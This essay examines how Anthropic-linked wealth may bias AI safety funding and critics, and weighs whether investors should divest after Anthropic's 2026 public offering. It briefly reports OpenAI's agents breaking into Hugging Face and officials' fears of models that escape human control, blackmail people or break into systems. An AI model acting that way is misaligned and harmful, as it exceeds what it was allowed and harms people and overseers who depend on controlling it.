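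Most of this money has not been promised to AI safety, and much of it may go to malaria nets, cash for poor households or animal welfare. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. Most of what Coefficient has given so far came from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. Safety groups therefore depend on Anthropic's shares less for their current budgets than for the growth they hope for, though hoping for future funding can also make people cautious.

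### People with ties to both sides

Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president and now works for the company, where he led the rewrite of its safety policy in February 2026. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy had a similar conflict of interest while he sat on Anthropic's board, because a director owes loyalty to the company and a grantmaker has to judge whether its critics deserve money. His departure from the board ended that particular conflict but also left the board without the director Tallinn had wanted there.

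The social ties are much wider. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI lab combined. Dario Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark, and Amanda Askell, the philosopher who asked whether we can offset immorality and now works at Anthropic, have all pledged at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient.

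These ties could have formed without any plot, because few people took the dangers of AI seriously ten years ago, and those who did tended to meet, work together and sometimes marry. But the ties make it hard to find a reviewer who is both expert and independent. Anthropic's new policy recommends that labs have outside bodies review their safety claims, and requires those bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky has acknowledged that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer that hopes for such donations has a financial reason not to offend Anthropic, even if it owns no shares.

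### How a conflict can work without dishonesty

Donors influence a field mainly by choosing whom to support. Anthropic employees probably took their jobs because they think a careful lab should build advanced AI. When they read funding proposals, they may sincerely see more merit in research that helps labs build AI safely than in a campaign to stop the labs. Karnofsky has argued for work that helps companies reduce risk without slowing them down, and a donor who agrees will fund that work. The researchers then hire more staff while the campaigners run short of money, and after a few years most professionals in the field share the donor's view, even if nobody has changed their mind.

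Grantees may also hold back from criticising Anthropic. Suppose the director of a research group wants to sign a letter criticising the company, but thinks there is a 5 percent chance that signing will cost her a $4 million donation. Her expected loss is $200,000, perhaps a researcher's pay for a year. Her name would be one of a thousand and would hardly affect how the public received the letter, so she can decline to sign in good conscience. If every director reasons this way, the letter will lack the signatures of the people who know the subject best. Each investor in the invented round of ten faced the same problem.

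The third problem affects even trustees who care only about safety. Imagine a foundation that holds $3 billion of Anthropic stock and $1 billion of other assets, and gives away 10 percent of the total each year. Its trustees must decide whether to support a law that would make AI safer but reduce Anthropic's share price by 30 percent. The foundation would lose $900 million, and its grants would fall from $400 million a year to $310 million. The trustees own no shares themselves, but they have to count $90 million a year of lost safety work as a cost of the law. They might oppose a good law for unselfish reasons, and would find this bias harder to notice than a temptation to enrich themselves.

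Large swings in the share price also make planning hard. Anthropic's stock opened at $111.50 on its first day of trading and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. Over roughly the same period, TechCrunch's estimate of the combined value of the fund, the employees' pledges and the match fell by $12 billion. Coefficient has given away less than that since 2014, just over $8 billion according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

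The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that if AI shares fall, the budget for checking the labs will shrink just when they need more checking. A mission hedger expects the opposite, that the need for checking will fall along with the shares. Which is right depends on why the shares fall. Safety groups can manage with less money if AI progress has stalled, but if a serious accident has frightened investors, they will have less money and more to do.

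### What medicine has learned about sponsors

Medical researchers have measured how results differ according to who paid for a study. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) pooled evidence from 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by source of funding. They wrote the review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research.

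| What the review compared | Sponsored studies relative to others | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product worked | 1.27 times as likely | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 times as likely | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 times as likely | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions that agreed with the results | 0.83 times as likely | 0.70 to 0.98 |

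If 50 of every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The estimate for harms is too uncertain to show whether sponsored and independent studies differ.

The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard measures of quality, and better at keeping patients and researchers from knowing who had received which treatment. But a company can meet these standards and still get a flattering result, for example by testing its drug against too low a dose of an older one. It can also describe a modest benefit generously. Some of the gap may not be bias, because companies have reason to pay for trials of products that are likely to work.

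Industry-funded drug trials are only loosely comparable to AI safety research. A drug company often designs the trial of its own product and may control the data, whereas Coefficient is separate from Anthropic, and a grantee studying AI models does not normally need its donors' permission to publish. But drug trials also have regulators, registered plans and agreed measures of success, which leave less room for interpretation than a researcher has in deciding whether a model's odd behaviour is alarming. The closest parallel would be a group that takes large gifts from Anthropic's employees and then evaluates Anthropic's models. The medical evidence suggests that such a group would choose less probing questions and write more favourable conclusions rather than invent results, though we cannot infer the size of the effect from it.

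### The evidence from 2026

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, its critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say that Anthropic warns of AI that improves itself and escapes human control, "yet races to build it first", and that it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement, and more than 1,000 people signed it within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

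*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the Center's charges that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The signatories agree on little else. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants companies to build AI as fast as possible. Some have commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin, for instance, co-founded xAI, an Anthropic rival, and now runs another AI company.

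Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, says that some groups backed the statement in private but feared for their funding. His account is the most direct evidence of self-censorship, and it is what one would expect if grantees hoped for a share of Anthropic's wealth. It is also difficult to check, because anyone who kept quiet out of fear is unlikely to confirm it. Hendrycks wanted signatures and had a reason to think well of the people who withheld them. Some groups may have agreed that Anthropic is racing but objected to the accusation that it is making a "reckless attempt to amass power". Others may have found it easier to blame their donors than to tell Hendrycks they disliked his text.

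Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of frontier AI, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient could also have turned her down because it thought her campaign would not work, and one refusal cannot show which reason was decisive. A better test would be to compare many applications of similar quality and check whether those that threatened Anthropic's business did worse, but only Coefficient has the records to do that.

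*Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), an article in the conservative *Washington Examiner*, alleges that Anthropic's allies fund organisations that warn the public about AI. The groups do have donors in common, and readers should know about them. But Open Philanthropy was funding work on AI risk before Anthropic existed, so the warnings cannot have begun as a service to the company. Common donors also don't show that Anthropic tells the groups what to say. The allegation would be stronger if these groups consistently attacked OpenAI and spared Anthropic.

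One case shows how such favouritism could arise. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI asked two outside groups to help investigate. One was Redwood Research, which had received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient in November 2025. Coefficient's main donors had put their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit, which could gain financially if a rival looked dangerous. Nobody has shown that this affected the investigation, and Redwood's chief scientist worked on it alongside two researchers from METR, an evaluator that refuses money from AI companies.

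Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Semafor, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," and said that Coefficient lacks the personal stakes others have in the quarrel between Anthropic and OpenAI. The interview, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and likely to be one of the two main channels for the new AI fortunes. Berger's description fits the sources of most of Coefficient's money so far, but it will become less accurate if Anthropic's employees entrust their gifts to Coefficient, which openly seeks donors who can give more than $250,000 a year.

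Many groups funded by these donors openly criticise Anthropic, which is strong evidence that the company has not silenced the field. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed the statement, although Moskovitz and Tuna have given the institute $1 million. So did Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had earlier received several grants from Open Philanthropy. The next day, Soares argued in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that people who choose to build superintelligence have an even greater duty to change the circumstances they say force them to race.

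These critics have less to lose by speaking out than the groups most likely to stay silent. A $1 million gift is small next to what Anthropic's employees could offer, and according to Transformer, MIRI and PauseAI are unlikely to get much of the employees' money whatever they say. The groups with most to gain are those that evaluate models, study alignment or design rules that Anthropic already favours. Their silence about the statement would be only weak evidence that money had influenced them, because they are also the groups most likely to disagree with it. On the evidence so far, Anthropic's money has not captured the AI safety field, though most of it has yet to arrive. It has given some groups a good reason to be careful about criticising the company.

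### Comparing the remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Transformer, for example, names its funder in the middle of its own article on the subject. Readers can then judge for themselves, but they still don't know how much to discount what they read, and they can't see which proposals a donor turned down or what criticism a grantee decided not to publish. Donors also have to disclose their financial interests, because a group can report a gift from a fund without knowing that the fund's value depends on Anthropic.

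Recusal works when the problem is one person's relationship. In its *Conflict of Interest Policy*, Coefficient Giving asks staff who recommend grants to list their relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests, and to update the list at least once a year. Depending on how serious a conflict is, its lawyers may tell the other approvers, bring in an independent reviewer or take the staff member off the grant. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list.

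The policy also discourages staff from joining nonprofits' boards, especially those of grantees, and suggests that they attend as observers instead, which avoids divided duties but leaves them without a vote. This is a marked change from 2017, when Open Philanthropy sought a seat on OpenAI's board for its own director.

These rules would have covered Karnofsky's ties to OpenAI's staff. They help much less when the donors or the whole field have the conflict. The public summary does not mention what donors own, and if Coefficient asked everyone with a friend at Anthropic to step aside, it would lose many of the people who understand the work.

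Selling the shares deals directly with the third problem, though it does nothing about friendships or shared opinions. Once the imaginary foundation holds a broad mix of investments instead, a law that hurts Anthropic would no longer cut its grants by much. But the foundation would give up any later gains on the shares. If Moskovitz and Tuna's nonprofit had sold everything when the stake was worth $500 million, it would have missed billions of dollars that may yet pay for useful work. It would also have lost a hedge against fast progress in AI. A sensible compromise is to announce a schedule and sell in equal parts over a year or two, so that trustees never have to decide whether to keep the shares while also deciding whether to support a law.

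Independent trustees could help choose grantees. Anthropic has tried something similar in its own governance. Its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust of "financially disinterested trustees" who can elect most of the company's directors. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Trustees of a charitable fund would need firmer protection, so donors would have to hand over the shares permanently, accept trustees with no stake in any lab, and give up their say over individual grants.

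Few of the current promises meet that standard. The founders can still withdraw their pledges, which gives them more power over organisations hoping for grants than if they had already given the money away, even if they never threaten to do so. Donor-advised funds, which many employees will probably use, also give the donor a say in where the money goes and have no deadline for paying it out.

Groups can also look for money elsewhere, but the obvious sources have problems of their own. Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was an early investor in Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation, which plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, depends on OpenAI for its wealth. A group supported by donors from both labs might feel free to criticise either one, but would still have reason to avoid proposals that would hurt both. Governments have no shares to protect, but Berger says official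 safety institutes in America and Britain have struggled to keep their staff. In October 2025 Coefficient called for more funders, admitting that much of the money came from it and that it might have blind spots. Anthropic's employees could become such funders, but only if they made their own funding decisions instead of leaving them to Coefficient.

METR has gone furthest in refusing money linked to AI companies. It takes none from the companies, their executives or people it works with on major decisions about risk, and says it has been stricter still in practice. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses gifts from frontier developers and from their employees. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, does accept money from large labs. Transformer asked about such policies in early 2026 and found that the Center for AI Safety and MIRI, two of Anthropic's fiercest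 critics, had published no policy on gifts from lab employees.

If every safety group followed METR, some valuable research would go unfunded, so the rules should depend on what a group does. A malaria charity can take Anthropic's money without misleading anyone, and so can a team working on a technical problem if others can check its results. A group that judges Anthropic's models, or advises governments on how to regulate the company, should refuse gifts from Anthropic's staff or keep them to a small enough part of its budget that it could lose them without dismissing anyone. Donors who want their gains to offset the risks of investing also have reason to respect these limits, because they cannot count on groups that are afraid to oppose the lab to provide that offset. Moskovitz and Tuna could start by naming the nonprofit that holds their shares and saying when it intends to sell.

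## Anthropic's public offering and the case for divesting

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq, and anyone with a brokerage account could buy part of a frontier lab. Until then, only donors, venture firms, cloud companies and a few other large investors had had to decide whether to fund one. Pension trustees and ordinary savers now face that decision too, and some of Anthropic's first backers have to decide whether to sell. Divestment means selling shares, or refusing to buy them, for moral reasons. Campaigners have used it against apartheid, tobacco and oil, but it is less clear how it could affect an AI race.

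### What Anthropic sold

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had planned, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). News reports differ on the total raised because their figures include different things.

| What the total includes | Amount |
|---|---|
| The public offering as first priced, 980 million shares | $81.3 billion |
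| The same, plus 147 million extra shares that the banks had an option to buy | $93.5 billion |
| Anthropic's part of that, leaving out about $2 billion for existing shareholders who sold | $91.6 billion |
| The full public offering plus the $26 billion private sale, mostly to suppliers | $119.5 billion |
| What Anthropic expected to keep after fees and expenses | About $117 billion |

The first figure appears in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) and the last in Zinner. The others come from Anthropic's closing notice and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

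The valuations vary for similar reasons. Private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. At $83 a share, it was worth about $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", which includes shares that employees and others have a right to but do not yet hold. That implies about 18 billion shares, which would be worth $1.6 trillion at the second day's closing price of $88.91. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, puts the value at $1.76 trillion after the first day and says it later slipped closer to $1 trillion. With 18 billion shares, $1 trillion would mean a price of about $55, so either the stock had fallen sharply or the lower figure counts fewer shares.

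Buyers got a claim on future profits but very little control over the company. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the general vote, so they can outvote all other shareholders combined. That vote fills only three of the seven board seats, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust fills the other four.

Anthropic's registration statement also gave buyers more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. In a passage quoted by NPR, Anthropic warned that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society if not developed and deployed responsibly". Anthropic added that it could not be sure its safeguards would work. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing said little about the risks to people other than investors. Mowshowitz also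 found the discussion of existential risk brief. In his reading, Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

Companies list every danger they can think of partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's directors believe. It is better evidence of what buyers in the offering could have known. They can argue that the risk is small or that Anthropic reduces it, but not that it was undisclosed.

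### Requests for delay

The *New York Times* published Moskovitz's statement that "A.I. is moving too fast" on the day trading began, after Anthropic had sold the shares. He had voiced similar worries on social media. According to the article, which Jacobine posted in part, he had also donated to OpenAI early on and fallen out with its leaders as it became more of a business. Anthropic was therefore the second lab he had supported and then criticised.

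In October Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, asked Dario Amodei to delay the offering because of growing concerns about safety and security, as Digital Journal's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026) reports. The city held less than $10 million in Anthropic through private markets, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*, a Chinese news item that relays CNBC. Anthropic reportedly contacted the comptroller within days, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026) does not report an outcome. SOC Investment Group, which campaigns on behalf of union pension funds, asked Morgan Stanley to postpone the sale and published a letter on 10 November urging prospective investors to be cautious.

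Officials from Maryland, Illinois, Colorado, Connecticut and New Mexico wrote to Amodei and the board shortly before the shares went on sale. The fullest account is 东方财富网's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026), on a Chinese financial site. The officials wanted Anthropic to do the following before trading began:

- explain how it would manage the dangers it had described, including models that escape human control, blackmail people or break into real systems
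- give shareholders real power to hold its leaders to account, set an end date for the founders' special voting rights, and disclose more about how the trust works
- promise public reports on how delaying a model would affect its revenue, cash and ability to pay its debts

Laura Montoya, New Mexico's treasurer, called these minimum requirements and said they should apply to every AI company that wants public money.

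Anthropic went ahead with the offering on schedule and got a higher price than it had planned. None of these letters stopped or postponed the sale, though some of the officials may still get some of the information they asked for.

Their requests also conflict with one another. Ending the founders' control would make Anthropic more accountable to its shareholders, many of whom bought the stock because they expect fast growth. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that if a safety decision hurts profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to pressure the company. The founders' power to outvote everyone else makes Anthropic safer or more dangerous depending on whether they are more cautious than the other shareholders.

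The proposed reports on delays seem more useful. If investors already know roughly what a three-month delay would cost, they are less likely to panic when one happens, and managers have less reason to fear announcing it.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the release on 30 November and its shares rose. This one early test counts against the fear that shareholders always punish caution. But investors may have taken the pause as a sign that the model was unusually powerful, and they might react differently to a year-long pause.

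### Buying from Anthropic and buying from a shareholder

About 98 percent of the money from the public offering, before fees, went to Anthropic, so someone who paid $83 for a share in the offering was almost certainly funding the lab's work. Anyone who bought the same share the next afternoon paid another investor instead.

Later trading still affects Anthropic indirectly through the share price. If it wants to raise another $10 billion, it must sell about 120 million new shares at $83, or about 133 million at $75. It also pays its staff partly in shares, so a lower price makes hiring more expensive. But a lower price does not reduce the money the company already has, and Anthropic can still raise the full $10 billion by selling a slightly larger stake.

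The banks could probably also have sold any one buyer's shares to someone else, since demand had pushed the price above the planned range. And Anthropic was not short of cash. Zinner reports that it had $131 billion before the offering, and that $70.7 billion of its commitments falls due in the year from the end of September. The new money matters more for later years, since the commitments total roughly $900 billion.

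### How many investors would have to refuse

A large group of investors could change a company's behavior by refusing to hold its shares, even though one investor's refusal may change nothing. The economists Robert Heinkel, Alan Kraus and Josef Zechner modelled this in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (2001). When some investors refuse to hold a polluting company, the others must hold more of it than they would like. This exposes them to more of the company's risk, so they will pay less for its shares. A lower share price raises the company's cost of capital, which is the return it must offer to attract money. If this costs the company more than cleaning up, it cleans up. In the model, with realistic numbers, no polluter would reform unless investors with more than 20 percent of all investors' money refused to hold polluters. At the time, green investors held at most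 10 percent.

Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen were more sceptical in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021). They estimated that existing ethical investment changed companies' cost of capital by less than 0.005 percentage points. To change it by more than one percentage point, ethical investors would need over 80 percent of all investable money.

A standard formula of this kind gives a rough idea of what a boycott of Anthropic could do:

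rise in cost of capital = *m* × *g* / (1 − *g*) × *w* × *v* × (1 − *c*²)

Here *m* is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe bonds, *g* is the fraction of invested money that belongs to investors who refuse to hold Anthropic, and *w* is Anthropic's fraction of the stock market's total value. Anthropic's variance, a measure of how much its price fluctuates, is *v* times the market's, and *c* is the correlation between its returns and those of other shares. The last term accounts for investors' ability to offset some of Anthropic's risk with other shares when their prices move together.

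Suppose *m* is 5 percentage points, *w* is 2 percent, *v* is 4 and *c* is 0.5. Suppose also that investors value Anthropic as a stream of profits that grows forever at a rate four percentage points below its cost of capital. The last column of the table applies the lower price to the $91.6 billion Anthropic raised from the public.

| Investors' money that refuses | Rise in cost of capital | Fall in share price | Money lost in the offering |
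|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.03 points | 0.8 percent | $0.8 billion |
| 20 percent | 0.08 points | 1.8 percent | $1.7 billion |
| 50 percent | 0.3 points | 7 percent | $6.4 billion |
| 80 percent | 1.2 points | 23 percent | $21 billion |

Even a boycott by half of the world's investors would have cost Anthropic only about 7 percent of the money from its offering. If Anthropic had then cut its research computing by the same percentage, Gan's assumption about computing and progress implies that its progress would have slowed by about 3.5 percent. Anthropic could also have avoided the cut by selling more shares. These estimates depend on their assumptions, and Anthropic would have lost more money if the remaining investors could not or would not buy so much of one company. But the estimates would have to be wrong by a large factor before a boycott of ordinary size could slow the lab much.

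The boycott of apartheid South Africa supports the same conclusion. In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (1999), Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan found that political and shareholder pressure had little visible effect on the share prices of companies with operations there.

### Selling or voting

Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compare divestment with voting in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). They assume that most people care about strangers at least a little. For example, a shareholder might own ten Anthropic shares, worth $830, and vote on a safety rule that would reduce the company's value by 1 percent, or $15 billion, and spare the public $45 billion of harm. If she votes as though her vote will decide the matter, she compares a personal loss of $8.30 with a net gain to society of $30 billion. Even if she values a dollar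 for strangers a millionth as much as a dollar for herself, that gain is worth $30,000 to her, so she votes for the rule.

Selling her shares would do much less good, because other investors would buy them at almost the same price. It would also leave her with a slightly worse mix of investments. Broccardo and her co-authors conclude that voting produces the best result for society if a majority of investors are even slightly public-spirited, while divestment does so only if everyone is strongly public-spirited. If most investors are purely selfish, divestment works better than voting, though neither generally works well.

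This is usually an argument for keeping shares, but Anthropic's voting rules weaken it. Outside shareholders cannot form a majority, so the founders can pass or block a safety rule however the others vote. A public-spirited outsider at Anthropic is therefore in much the same position as a public-spirited minority in the model, for whom selling may be the better of two weak options.

Shareholder votes on AI at other companies have been advisory, with fairly modest aims. In December 2023, about a fifth of the votes at Microsoft backed a request by the investment firm Arjuna Capital for a report on misinformation from generative AI. In early 2024, a proposal from the American union federation AFL-CIO that Apple disclose how it uses AI won about 37 percent. Both failed, though companies often respond to a large minority. Neither proposal addressed catastrophic risk, and no resolution asking a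 frontier lab to slow down seems to have reached a vote. As the federal rule stood in 2025, a shareholder had to own $25,000 of stock for a year before proposing a resolution, so people who bought in Anthropic's offering may have to wait until late 2027.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against its stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Shareholders in a listed company of this kind can sue to enforce that duty if together they own at least $2 million of its stock, or 2 percent of the company if that is less. Judges give directors wide freedom in striking the balance, so a suit would probably succeed only in an extreme case. But the public cannot sue to enforce the duty, and an investor who sells all her shares gives up her right to do so.

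### One pension fund's choice

Several American public pension plans already stand to gain from Anthropic's success, according to Hornstein's *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*. WWAY's *North Carolina's Anthropic investment could benefit state workers, retirees* (2026) describes one case. Some of these plans invested through venture funds and cannot sell until the funds' managers do.

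Suppose a pension fund has $50 billion, including $1 billion of ordinary Anthropic shares it can sell at any time. Its trustees think the AI race is dangerous. On the assumptions used above, and a total market of $75 trillion, selling the shares would increase Anthropic's cost of capital by about 0.0002 percentage points. If Anthropic later sold $10 billion of new shares, it would raise roughly $500,000 less.

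The sale could matter more to the fund's members. If Anthropic's shares returned 30 percentage points more than other shares the following year, members would miss out on $300 million, or 0.6 percent of their savings. If the shares returned 30 points less, members would be better off by the same amount. Nobody knows which is more likely, so the expected cost of selling is small, but trustees would have to explain the result to retired teachers either way.

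The trustees also have to reinvest the $1 billion. If they spread it over the rest of the market, and Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon make up 15 percent of that market, they will buy $150 million of shares in companies that are also in the race. Selling only Anthropic makes sense if it is worse than its rivals, or if the trustees mainly want to make a public statement about a company whose whole business is frontier AI.

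If the fund keeps its shares, it has about 0.05 percent of the general vote and easily enough stock to take part in a lawsuit. It also has a financial interest in caution. If racing raised Anthropic's value by 10 percent, the fund would gain $100 million, but its members would be worse off on average if racing also added more than a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe that destroyed all the fund's investments. Selling the Anthropic shares would not protect members from that catastrophe. The trustees' duty to their members is therefore a better reason to press labs and governments for restraint than to divest.

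### Moral reasons to sell

Some arguments for divestment do not depend on its effect on the company, such as the argument that people should not profit from wrongdoing. In *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Daniel Butt argues that people who benefit from an injustice can owe compensation to its victims even if they did not commit it. If Anthropic is wrongly exposing the public to danger, its shareholders gain from that, even those who bought their shares from other investors rather than from the company.

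But someone who bought at $1 and sells at $83 has profited from the company's conduct just as surely as someone who holds on. If the objection is to the profit, she has to give it away, ideally to efforts that reduce the danger to the people at risk. Moskovitz and Tuna came close to this when they moved their stake into a nonprofit. The objection is weaker for a new buyer. The $83 price already includes the profits that investors expect, so most of the gain from Anthropic's past conduct has gone to earlier owners.

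Another argument is that people should not take part in a wrong, even if their participation makes no difference. Kutz's account supports this for investors who want Anthropic to win the race and buy shares to be part of it. It applies less clearly to someone who owns a little of every large company and has never thought about Anthropic. Nearly all small shareholders would be near the bottom of Lepora and Goodin's scale, because their part is marginal and they plan nothing.

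Selling is also an odd way to stop taking part, because someone else has to take the seller's place. If owning the shares is wrong, the seller has helped another person do wrong. The seller can reasonably answer that the buyer sincerely thinks Anthropic does good and is free to act on that view, but this makes divestment look more like a matter of personal conscience than a rule for everyone. Investors who refuse to buy the shares at all avoid this problem.

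The most practical argument for divesting is that it stigmatizes the company. Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury reviewed earlier campaigns in *Stranded Assets and the Fossil Fuel Divestment Campaign* (2013). They concluded that divestment does little direct damage to a company's finances, but can make it harder for the company to hire, win contracts and resist regulation. Restrictive laws followed almost every campaign they reviewed. Some of those laws would probably have passed anyway, since public anger leads to both campaigns and laws.

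Stigma might hurt an AI lab more than an oil company, because a lab depends on a small number of researchers who have other offers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day it listed. A well-known investor who sells adds to this pressure only if they publicly explain why. Wei Dai's refusal in 2021 had little public effect because he made it quietly.

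The pressure may also fall on the wrong company. Anthropic is an easy target because its shares trade publicly and it often talks about safety. If it is more careful than its rivals, a campaign that drives its researchers to them could make AI development less safe. Campaigners can reduce this risk by holding all frontier labs to the same published standard.

### Moral reasons to keep the shares

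Many investors who worry about AI fear that if they sell their shares, less careful owners will buy them. This matters when the shares carry real power, as they did when Anthropic was small and wanted Tallinn's approval. It matters much less now, because public shareholders cannot outvote the founders.

Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left, and outside votes might then count for more. An investor could keep her shares for that reason, but she would have to be confident that dangerous AI will not arrive before then.

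Owners can also ask questions that companies feel obliged to answer, but a prominent public official needs few shares, or none, to get a response. When Anthropic reportedly contacted New York City's comptroller, the city had less than $10 million in the company, which was worth over a trillion. He probably got a response because he oversees large pension funds and can attract press attention, which would still have been true if he had sold the city's stake.

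Pension trustees and fund managers also have to consider that the money belongs to other people, who may not share their views. This rules out expensive symbolic divestment that the members never approved, but it doesn't require trustees to own every profitable company. A fund can leave out one stock at little expected cost, and it can ask its members what they want. Venture capitalists also cite their clients' interests, but unlike most pension trustees, they take a large cut of the profits.

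### Early holders, index funds and new buyers

Someone who backed Anthropic in 2021 cannot undo her contribution by selling, because the lab spent her money long ago. She has the largest profit, so the argument about benefiting from wrongdoing applies most strongly to her, and what she does with the money matters more than when she sells. She also gets the most attention from journalists. Moskovitz's unease made news because he was criticising a company he had funded. Voicing it a month earlier, when New York City's comptroller had just asked for a delay, might have had more influence.

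The manager of an index fund has to buy Anthropic shares once the company joins the index, and she normally buys them from other shareholders rather than from the company, so she bears little responsibility for the purchase. But she decides how to vote the fund's shares, and large index managers hold enough of companies such as Microsoft that several of them voting together could raise support for a proposal from a fifth of the vote to a majority. A saver who objects to the labs can choose a fund that excludes them. This will usually cost her little and achieve little, and it seems too harsh to blame her if she doesn't.

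A person who buys new shares from a lab has the clearest choice, because her money goes to the lab itself, she has had the chance to read its warning, and nothing forces her to buy. If she believes the lab is wrongly adding to the race, she should not buy, even though someone else will probably buy the shares instead. She has no reason to divest if she believes the lab makes the race safer, but she should be able to say what evidence would change her mind.

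New buyers also have a chance to act together that later shareholders lack, because a company wants their goodwill while it is still collecting orders. The officials who wrote to Anthropic used that chance late and did not say they would refuse to buy. OpenAI filed preliminary papers for its own listing in June 2026, but Altman said in September that the company had postponed it. Pension funds that want safety plans or reports on the cost of delays could agree on their terms now, publish them, and promise not to buy shares in the offering of any lab that does not meet them.
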